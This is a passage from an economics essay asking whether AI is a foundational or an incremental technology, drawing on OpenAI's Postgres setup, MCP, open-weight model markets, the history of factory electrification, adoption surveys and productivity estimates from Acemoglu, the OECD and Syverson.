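AI services run on older foundational technologies, including Linux. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI keeps much of the data behind ChatGPT and its API in a Postgres database. One main server handles every change to the database, and nearly 50 copies around the world handle most read requests. Microsoft hosts the database on Azure, where the Postgres service runs on Linux.

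According to Zhang, an overload can start when a cache (a store of recent answers that spares the database) fails and a surge of requests reaches Postgres. Replies slow down, and programs that don't get one in time resend their requests, which adds to the load. This can degrade all of ChatGPT and the API, and with them the shop's assistant. The worst incident in the year before January 2026 came when OpenAI launched an image generator. More than 100 million people signed up within a week, and changes to the database rose more than tenfold.

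If OpenAI's main server fails, a standby can take over, and the copies can keep answering queries. But Postgres is a poor fit for some of this work because it copies the whole row when a program changes a single field, which is wasteful when there are many changes. OpenAI now puts new tables in other systems, such as Microsoft's Cosmos DB, and is moving some of the heaviest work there.

OpenAI would have to change hundreds of places in its software to split its existing Postgres database among several main servers. That could take months or years, so the company has no near-term plan to do it. The database fits EvoArch's explanation of why imperfect protocols survive, because so much depends on it that replacing it would be harder than putting up with its faults. Most applications on OpenRouter could change their language model with much less work.

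AI can be foundational even though it depends on Linux and Postgres, as Postgres is, though it usually runs on Linux. But this dependence means that AI sits above them in the stack, and that every product built on a language model makes Linux harder to replace.

### Which part of AI could last

One company's model could become the base for other products if platform effects set in, meaning that each new user or developer makes the model more valuable to the others. Bresnahan and Yin (2010) describe two earlier cases in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*. In the first, IBM's mainframes attracted business software, which attracted more customers, and soon no rival could enter that market directly. Progress slowed because customers depended on IBM's choices. Meanwhile, minicomputers and workstations developed among users whom mainframes served badly, until they were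 good enough to take IBM's customers. The second case was the Windows PC, which Bresnahan and Yin saw as halfway through the same sequence in 2010.

Language models don't yet have a feedback loop that strong, because an application written for one model usually runs on another with some adjustment. Such a loop could form around something customers can't take with them when they switch, such as an assistant's memory of years of their work.

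An open-weight model avoids several of these problems. A shop that downloads its own copy can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the model, and the copy doesn't change unless the shop changes it. Customers can also buy the same model from competing suppliers, in some cases more than 20. Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores.

Open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic has swung widely. Demirer and colleagues show that it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third late in the year. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* gives 69.1% in a later, undated snapshot. These figures cover only one marketplace and exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

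Use of open-weight models has also spread out instead of settling on one model. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight traffic, but a year later no model had more than 25%. Linux benefits from a common version that thousands of people contribute fixes to. When someone improves a copy of an open-weight model, the result is usually a separate model, and the original developer's next release may not include the improvement. So open-weight models are shared infrastructure in that many firms can use and adapt them, but they don't yet accumulate contributions as Linux does.

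The best match for the hourglass may be the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The shop could put its order records behind an MCP server, a program that lists the operations available to an AI application and the information each one needs. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model picks the order-lookup operation, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result. With 10 AI applications and 50 tools, MCP replaces up to 500 separate connections with 60.

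The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies only how to describe and call a tool; the model still has to choose the right one. Anthropic's competitors soon adopted it, beginning with OpenAI in March 2025, and Anthropic transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that December. A company that adopts MCP therefore doesn't have to commit to Claude.

MCP's position is still much weaker than IP's. Within months of publishing the protocol, its developers replaced its original method for connecting to remote servers. Beck's spanning layer is the only way to reach what lies beneath it, but agents can reach other software without MCP. A capable agent can read the documentation of an ordinary programming interface and write the code to use it, so better models could make MCP less necessary. If MCP does last, the foundation will be a way of connecting models to other software, and a firm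 could depend on it for decades while replacing its model every year.

### Replaceable, like electricity

AI could be foundational even if products can easily switch between models. A factory can switch electricity suppliers without changing its machines, but electricity is still foundational because the factory can't run without it. Language models could become a commodity input in the same way, as the social-saving figures for the shop suggested.

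The market for AI models is not yet a pure commodity market, where a seller who charged 10% more than others for the same thing would lose almost every customer. Demirer and colleagues studied open-weight models that several companies sell in nearly identical form, and estimated that a supplier who raises its price by 10% loses only about 10% of its traffic in the short run. Some suppliers are faster or more reliable, and some customers may not bother to compare. OpenRouter also chooses the supplier automatically for some users, partly by price, so customers' own sensitivity to price may be even lower than the estimate. Different models vary more than versions of the same model from different suppliers, and most customers in 2025 paid much more for closed models than for open-weight ones with similar scores.

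Electricity suppliers also have to meet common standards for voltage and frequency, so a motor runs the same on any supplier's current. The shared request format for language models lets the shop switch to another model, but it doesn't ensure that the new model's answers will be equivalent, so the shop still has to check them.

AI can be foundational even if individual models are easy to replace, as the comparison with electricity shows. Showing that it already is foundational would also require many products that would not work without some model. Factories and homes came to depend on electricity as people filled them with machines that needed it. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, three of the same economists, write in a 2026 article that the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy, except for a few industries" (quoted in asator, *KI ist anders*).

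## What the speed of adoption shows

Factories took decades to come to depend on electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. But in 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. That share rose to about half by 1920 and about 80% by 1930.

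### From one engine to many motors

The best-known explanation of the delay is in David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its motion to each machine. Builders gave factories several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, and owners placed machines where the shaft could reach them, even if that did not suit the order of the work. The shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

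Many owners who bought an electric motor at first used it to turn the old shaft and left the rest of the factory as it was. The bigger change came when they gave each machine its own motor. Suppose turning the shafts and belts takes 30 horsepower and each of 40 machines takes 1. With every machine running, the old arrangement needs 70 horsepower and separate motors need 40. With only four running, the old arrangement needs 34 and separate motors need 4.

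Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* considers this energy saving less important than the extra output factories got from the same workers and equipment. Without a shaft, owners could put the machines on one floor in the order the work was done, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But this layout usually required a new building, and an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to abandon it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links these new factories to the faster productivity growth in American manufacturing after the First World War.

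The horsepower figures combine motors that turned old shafts with motors built into machines. So even for electricity, the adoption figures rose before the reorganisation that brought most of the benefit.

David wanted to persuade economists that computers in 1990 were about where electricity had been in 1900, some 20 years after the main breakthroughs. The history of electricity shows that an important technology can look disappointing for that long. But supporters of any disappointing technology, including blockchain, could make the same comparison, so it can't show that the technology will turn out to be important.

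### How long countries have taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention on average, with newer technologies arriving sooner. Steam and motor ships took over a century on average, and the internet took less than 20 years.

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. They attribute the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century to this gap in use.

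Generative AI had almost no arrival lag if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because people in most countries could immediately open it in a browser. How much they use it is harder to measure.

### Why one survey finds 17% and another 88%

Baily and colleagues compare four American and international surveys from late 2025 and early 2026, whose results range from 17% to 88%:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
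|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A representative sample of American employers, excluding farms | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17% of firms |
| McKinsey | 1,993 people in 105 countries, many at large companies | Their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function | 88% of respondents |
| Gallup | 23,717 American employees | They used AI in their job at least a few times a year | 50% of workers, 13% daily |
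| Pew | American workers | They used AI for at least some of their work | 21% of workers |

(Baily and colleagues date the Gallup figures to the end of 2025. According to Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, they come from February 2026, and the figure for the previous quarter was 46%.)

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26 used AI, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The second figure is higher because firms that use AI are larger on average, while a bakery with three employees and a bank with 30,000 each count as one firm in the first. For example, suppose that large firms are 10% of all firms and employ 60% of workers, and that 43% of large firms and 15% of small ones use AI. These invented shares would give the same two figures.

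Baily and colleagues think McKinsey's heavier coverage of large corporations explains much of the gap between 17% and 88%. It can't explain all of it, because even in October 2026 the Census figure for firms with at least 250 employees was only 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). McKinsey's respondents are also a convenience sample, so people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The Census sample is representative by design, but only about 10% of the firms replied.

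An Atlanta Fed survey of executives found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to a Federal Reserve note reported by TechInformed. The comparable Census figure is 32%. Both figures give large firms more weight, which is another reason to look beyond firm size to explain the gap. The note's possible explanations include the wording of the questions, how much AI use respondents think is worth mentioning, how much they know about their own firm, and a wish to look up to date.

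The wording of a survey question can greatly change measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%, so treating the two series as one would show a boom that didn't happen. Pew's results also depend on the question. In February 2026, five months after the survey that gave 21%, Pew asked about using chatbots for tasks at work, and 38% of employed adults said they did (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

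Real growth since then is easier to see because the Census question has stayed the same. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Gallup found that 52% of workers used AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 15% using it daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). McKinsey's figure, which had little room to rise, reached 89% in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* mentions one recent survey that shows a decline in use at work.

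Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's result as 55.9% and explains that it covers businesses in Ramp's transaction data, so it may not hold for all businesses. The measure also excludes free use and counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

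### What firms do with it

Bonney and colleagues found that, of the firms in the Census survey that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. So a manufacturer that counts as an AI user is more likely to use AI for marketing than for production.

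Workers' tasks showed a similar pattern, with writing and editing first at 85%, followed by searching for information at 50% and analysing documents at 47%. Two thirds of firms using AI said that it helped people with their tasks without replacing any or creating new ones.

Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, therefore, employees had started using AI before the firm had decided to, so a manager who answers a survey may not know how much AI the firm uses. Electric motors could not have entered factories this way, because a worker could not bring one in and connect it to the shaft.

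### Faster than the PC, and running on it

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC 20% after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). In an earlier version of the paper, generative AI was used at work as widely as the PC had been at the same age. In the published version, AI is ahead of the PC at work, and further ahead of both technologies when home use is included.

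Comparisons of adoption speed depend on when the count starts. Comin and Hobijn count from a technology's invention, so their 45-year average can't be compared with a two-year figure counted from the first popular product. Language models and the internet both existed for years before most people had heard of them.

ChatGPT was also easier to start using than the PC or the internet. The basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, and the buyer then had to find software and learn to use it. Early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a telephone line. People who tried ChatGPT in 2022 already had a device and a connection, and paid nothing. AI's faster adoption is therefore partly due to the earlier spread of PCs and the internet.

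A new technology may also spread fast because it fits what people already do. Within a year, many sites were doing most of their programming in FORTRAN, partly because it ran on computers they already owned. FORTRAN turned out to be very important, but so did the electric motor, which spread slowly. ChatGPT's image generator attracted a huge number of users in its first week in 2025, and few would call that an economic turning point. Speed of adoption is a poor guide to whether AI is foundational or incremental.

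### Users, hours and reorganised work

"Adoption" can mean that more people use a technology, that people use it for more of their work, or that they reorganise the work around it. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask about users and hours every quarter. The figures below come from their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, its companion *Adoption Rate for Work*, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

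| United States, ages 18–64 | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for work | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that people say it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of workers who used AI in a given week rose by 39%, and the share of work hours spent using it rose by 54%. If those workers put in average hours, they used AI for about 14.5% of their time at the start and 16% (a little over six hours in a 40-hour week) at the end. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from new users. Executives use AI less. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that more than two thirds used AI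 regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

The share of hours is also the fairest figure to compare with the electric motor, because the historical series measures the share of power that came from motors, not how many factories had one. By that measure, AI in mid-2026 was roughly where the motor was in 1899. AI reached that level less than four years after ChatGPT's release, while the motor took about 18 years from the first power stations.

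Extending this trend is little help in predicting what comes next. The share of hours will reach half of all working time in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, but in a little over eight years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

AI use is also limited within most kinds of work. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, and the same was true for two out of five tasks. But no task had a rate above 70%, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) adds that fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate of at least 50%. People with almost the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all.

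Bick and colleagues also checked forecasts of which work AI would affect, including the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Individual scores explained between 7% and 44% of the differences in use across tasks. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, perhaps because of rules about data or limited technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more, as one would expect if people are fitting AI into existing jobs, because these workers can change their routines without asking anybody. People may still come to use AI for more tasks, since those who had learned to use it for one task tended to use it for others.

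There is less evidence that organisations have reorganised work. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought it had improved their productivity, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Counting only those who strongly agreed may miss some real changes. In a later Gallup survey, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how they worked with others (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

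Tinkoff and colleagues classify about 6% of their respondents' organisations as "high performers", which owe at least 5% of their operating profit to AI. These organisations tend to redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to the old ones. That matches the history of the factory, but well-managed companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. A larger share of respondents, almost a third, said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

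Generative AI has many users, so it does well on pervasiveness, the first criterion for a general-purpose technology. But the number of users and the hours they spend using it do not show whether they are making complementary innovations, which would appear mainly in new products and reorganised work.

Reorganisation also matters for the engineering question because it creates dependence. A factory that used one motor to turn its old shaft could go back to steam by reconnecting an engine, but this was no longer possible once it had replaced the shaft with 200 motors. Similarly, a shop can stop using AI tomorrow if its staff sometimes draft e-mails with a language model, but not if it has closed its call centre and relies on an assistant.

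Of the three kinds of adoption, reorganisation is the best evidence of whether AI is foundational or incremental. Its absence is weaker evidence than its presence, because the laser needed little reorganisation and some economists still count it as a general-purpose technology. A method of invention can also affect the whole economy through a few researchers. Stanford's monitor therefore calls widespread adoption "neither necessary nor sufficient for broader economic impact".

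### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into stages, each with its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
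| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people | Models that can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Diffusion consists of early adoption and adaptation. Fast progress at one stage doesn't necessarily speed up the next. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Slow adoption can also hold back innovation, because AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from being used. Narayanan cites the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

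Narayanan also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

Narayanan expects generative AI to play a part in most knowledge work, as the internet does, and compares its spread to the electrification of factories. So when he calls AI "normal", he does not mean that it is minor. Someone could accept his view and still call AI a general-purpose technology. He disagrees with people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years.

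Narayanan's slides put AI's share of working hours at 0.5% to 3.5%, as evidence that adoption happens "at human speed". That range now looks too low, since the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1% to 7% for late 2024. His argument holds, because most working hours still don't involve AI.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue, but still think the speed of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think AI is advancing quickly on tasks with checkable answers and lagging on open-ended ones. This makes their position harder to refute with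 a new benchmark record, because most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers.

### Would agents need less reorganisation?

A common reply is that the history of electricity applies only to technologies that users must build their work around. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an AI able to act as a "drop-in remote worker" would be much easier to adopt than a chatbot. Companies already know how to give a new employee an account, explain the job and assign work. If an agent could join in the same way and do the whole job, the company would not have to redesign anything first.

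The reply is somewhat persuasive for programming, where agents work in the same files and run the same tests as human programmers. But software companies had already spent decades developing complete records of every change and automatic tests, which suit agents. Many hospitals would first have to put their own work into a form that suits agents. Employers also rely on things an agent may not provide, such as someone to hold responsible for a mistake.

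Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents to McKinsey's surveys whose organisations were using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. If agents already needed little reorganisation, small firms should have found them about as easy to adopt as large firms did. Cost may explain part of the difference, and many of the agents in these surveys could do only parts of a job. The figures are therefore evidence that the agents of early 2026 still required firms to reorganise, but not that an agent that could replace an employee completely would.

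Such an agent would also make reorganisation less useful as a test. A company might replace half its staff with agents and keep the same departments, forms and meetings. By that test, AI would look like an incremental tool, although the company could no longer operate without it.

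## What productivity statistics show

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a company replaced half its staff with AI agents and produced as much as before, its labour productivity would rise even if it kept all the same forms and meetings. Productivity statistics can therefore reflect gains that surveys of adoption miss, but they are a much weaker guide to whether those gains will last.

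### The light bulb and the dynamo

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, the earlier version of their paper, use the light bulb to illustrate a temporary rise in productivity growth. Electric light helped people see their work better and avoid accidents. The gain was large because nearly all work needs light. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old rate.

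Baily and colleagues say the dynamo produced a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, because the new factory layouts and better equipment that followed it each brought a further gain.

Suppose a light bulb raises output by 10%, spread evenly over 20 years. It adds just under 0.5 percentage points to growth each year and then stops. A dynamo adds the same amount each year but doesn't stop:

| Years since the start | Extra output from the light bulb | Extra output from the dynamo |
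|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 40 | 10% | 21% |
| 60 | 10% | 33% |

A finding in year 15 that AI has added half a percentage point to annual growth would show that AI matters, but not whether it resembles a foundational technology or an incremental tool. Examining the invention itself doesn't settle the question either. Baily and colleagues point out that even the light bulb had effects beyond lighting, because demand for electric light led to central power stations.

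### Acemoglu's low forecast

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, multiplies two numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to that part's size. If boots make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to produce, total output rises by 0.1%.

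Acemoglu starts from the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues, which put about 20% of work within AI's reach. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. For the saving, he averages two experiments, one in which AI cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and one in which it made call-centre staff 14% more productive. That gives 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The result is

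0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%

over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn.

The 23% figure is the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for its own system. Language models don't require a firm to do this, and they have become much cheaper since the study.

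### Why the OECD's figures are higher

Economists at the OECD use the same method and get much larger numbers. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity. The top of that range would match the contribution of information technology in the 1990s boom.

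They differ from Acemoglu on all three inputs. They put the average gain on a task at 30% and count all of it, reasoning that someone who finishes sooner also frees a computer and an office. They expect 30% to 60% of American firms to use AI in their core work by 2034. In their faster scenarios they also include tasks that AI can speed up only with extra software. Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time gives a rough idea of how much each difference matters:

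| Change | Tasks exposed | Share of those that AI does | Saving | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| And fast adoption | 20% | 60% | 30% | 3.6% | 0.35 |
| And extra software | 47% | 60% | 30% | 8.5% | 0.8 |

The OECD team works sector by sector, so this calculation is not its own. The 47% is the human raters' figure from Eloundou and colleagues. The figure in the last row is about 13 times the one in the first. A factor of two comes from the saving on each task, and a factor of six from how much work AI does. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how widely AI spreads, and only a little about how much it helps the people who use it.

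The OECD's scenarios for AI adoption assume that it will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with speeds based on electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones. One of the two methods in a 2024 paper by Aghion and Bunel also assumes that AI's effect on productivity will resemble that of past technological revolutions, and predicts that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Because the method assumes that AI is comparable to technologies such as electricity, its prediction is not evidence that it is.

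Demand can also reduce the total productivity gain. If AI makes legal and financial advice much cheaper, people will buy only somewhat more of it and spend the rest of the money they save on services such as haircuts and nursing care, where AI helps less. Sectors with slow productivity growth then become a larger part of the economy and hold back the average, which economists call the Baumol effect. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) allows for this effect in a model of 65 American industries and still finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth.

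All the task-based estimates count only cost savings on things people already do. They leave out new kinds of products and faster research. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses the effect on research in a single sentence, although that effect could double productivity growth by itself. The same objection applies to the OECD's figures. Both sets of estimates measure AI's value only as an incremental tool, so their size is not evidence for or against the view that AI is a foundational technology.

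Baily and colleagues expect a "noteworthy" increase in productivity but give no number. They are cautious partly because machine learning and other information technology already contribute to the present trend, and that contribution may be fading. If it added 0.5 percentage points a year and then disappeared, generative AI would have to add 0.5 points to keep growth unchanged. The 2010s are another reason for caution, since firms had machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones, and productivity still grew slowly.

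### The J-curve

In August 2026, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson reviewed the evidence in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. The essay explains the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. The training and reorganisation that a general-purpose technology requires are an investment, since they cost money now and pay off later. But statisticians usually count only the cost of reorganising a firm, whereas they count a new office building as output.

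A hypothetical economy has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For five years, four of them stop producing and redesign the work around AI. In the sixth year they return to production, and the new organisation lets the 100 workers produce 108 units in total. Three of those units are an ordinary return on the 20 worker-years invested in the redesign.

| Period | Measured productivity | Productivity if statisticians counted the investment |
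|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1–5 | 96 | 100 |
| From year 6 | 108 | 105 |

Measured productivity first dips and then overshoots, forming a J-shaped curve. In year six it rises by 12.5%, although the real improvement is about 5%. It overshoots because the new organisation now helps produce the output but is not counted as an input.

Syverson reports that the dip in measured productivity lasted well over a decade for some earlier technologies, and that the cumulative measurement error reached double-digit percentages. Slow measured growth during wide AI adoption would therefore not prove that AI had no effect.

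The J-curve effect can hide only a limited amount of productivity growth. In the example, measured growth is too low only in the first year, when the four workers change jobs. From the second year to the fifth, the measured level is wrong but the growth rate is right. Unmeasured investment could hide half a percentage point of growth every year for ten years only if its share of all work rose by half a point each year, or five points in total. In the United States, that increase would be the equivalent of roughly eight million full-time jobs spent on training and reorganising. Employees and managers should notice activity on that scale, yet surveys have so far found little reorganisation. If firms have hardly begun to redesign their work, the J-curve effect cannot be hiding much growth.

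### American productivity since 2022

Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since the middle of 2022 than it did in the 2010s, but more slowly than in the computer boom:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0 |
| 2010s | 1.5 |
| Mid-2022 to mid-2026 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

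The multi-year figures are from Syverson, and the 2024 figure is from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. The 2025 figure is from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reported the official revision. The latest figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Headlines usually give a different number. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports one quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is how much productivity would grow over a year if the next three quarters matched it. Annualizing multiplies any error in the quarterly figure by about four. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9% higher than a year before. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US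 productivity rebounds* warned at the time that one quarter does not make a trend. The Bureau first reported 2.8% growth for the following quarter and later revised this to 1.8%. Correcting the level of productivity by a quarter of one percent is enough to produce that change.

Measuring hours is also a problem. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The figure comes from the first release to use a new method for counting hours, which gives a higher growth rate than the old one.

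If American growth stayed at 2.2% instead of 1.5% for a decade, income per head would end up 7% higher. But Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because growth picked up before ChatGPT existed and while investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and founding companies at an unusual rate as the pandemic ended, which fits the timing better. AI may have begun to contribute since then, but the yearly figures don't show it. Growth was highest in 2024 and lower in 2025 and 2026, when many more people were using AI.

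Comparing sectors should be more informative, because a national event such as the end of the pandemic affects most of them. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the sector's use of AI in 2025. Sectors with more AI did tend to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It was weak largely because retail improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles. Syverson admits that excluding it is living "dangerously", and dropping the case that fits worst would strengthen almost any correlation. About half of the 2019–25 period also came before ChatGPT was released.

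### Building data centres and using AI

Spending on AI can raise GDP before anyone puts the technology to productive use. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, GDP rises by at most the other $40 million. If the builders and electricians working on the project produce about as much per hour as the average worker, output and hours rise together and productivity stays the same. A construction boom can therefore lift economic growth for years without raising output per hour.

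Once the data centre is running, an online shop might pay $1,000 for AI services. To avoid counting the same output twice, statisticians subtract what a business buys from what it sells. If the shop sells no more than before and needs no fewer hours, the AI company's contribution to GDP is $1,000 higher and the shop's is $1,000 lower. The economy gains only if the shop gets more done. (Households are different, because their subscriptions count as output at once, while their free use of a chatbot doesn't count at all.)

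Total factor productivity is the best check on whether data centres explain the faster growth, since it deducts the contribution of extra equipment. Syverson says it follows the same pattern as output per hour. So extra equipment per worker doesn't fully explain the acceleration, though this doesn't show that AI caused it.

People might also make the reverse mistake and conclude that AI had been useless if construction of data centres and power plants collapsed, because the collapse would reduce GDP even if every firm went on using AI as before. Baily and colleagues warn that companies cannot undo this spending, and that similar bets have been costly in the past when the forecasts were wrong.

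### Trials, company accounts and pay records

Outside programming, the best trials come from office work. In the call-centre study that Acemoglu used, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an assistant that suggested replies raised novices' productivity by about a third but hardly helped the most experienced staff. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, AI helped people write better texts in less time. Management consultants who used GPT-4 also worked faster and better on most of their tasks. But on one problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with AI reached the right answer less often than those without.

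AI has been harder to use productively in medicine. Baily and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists did not know how much to trust an AI's reading of a scan, so their combined results were disappointing. They also cite an assessment that hospitals often cannot justify AI on financial grounds alone. Most of these studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models might do better, but radiologists would still need a way to judge when to overrule them.

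Company surveys show smaller gains from AI than the trials do. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Baily and colleagues quote, more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings, although many reported lower costs in particular departments. Earnings are a poor guide to productivity because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. But when Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about productivity directly, over 80% also said AI had made no difference in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

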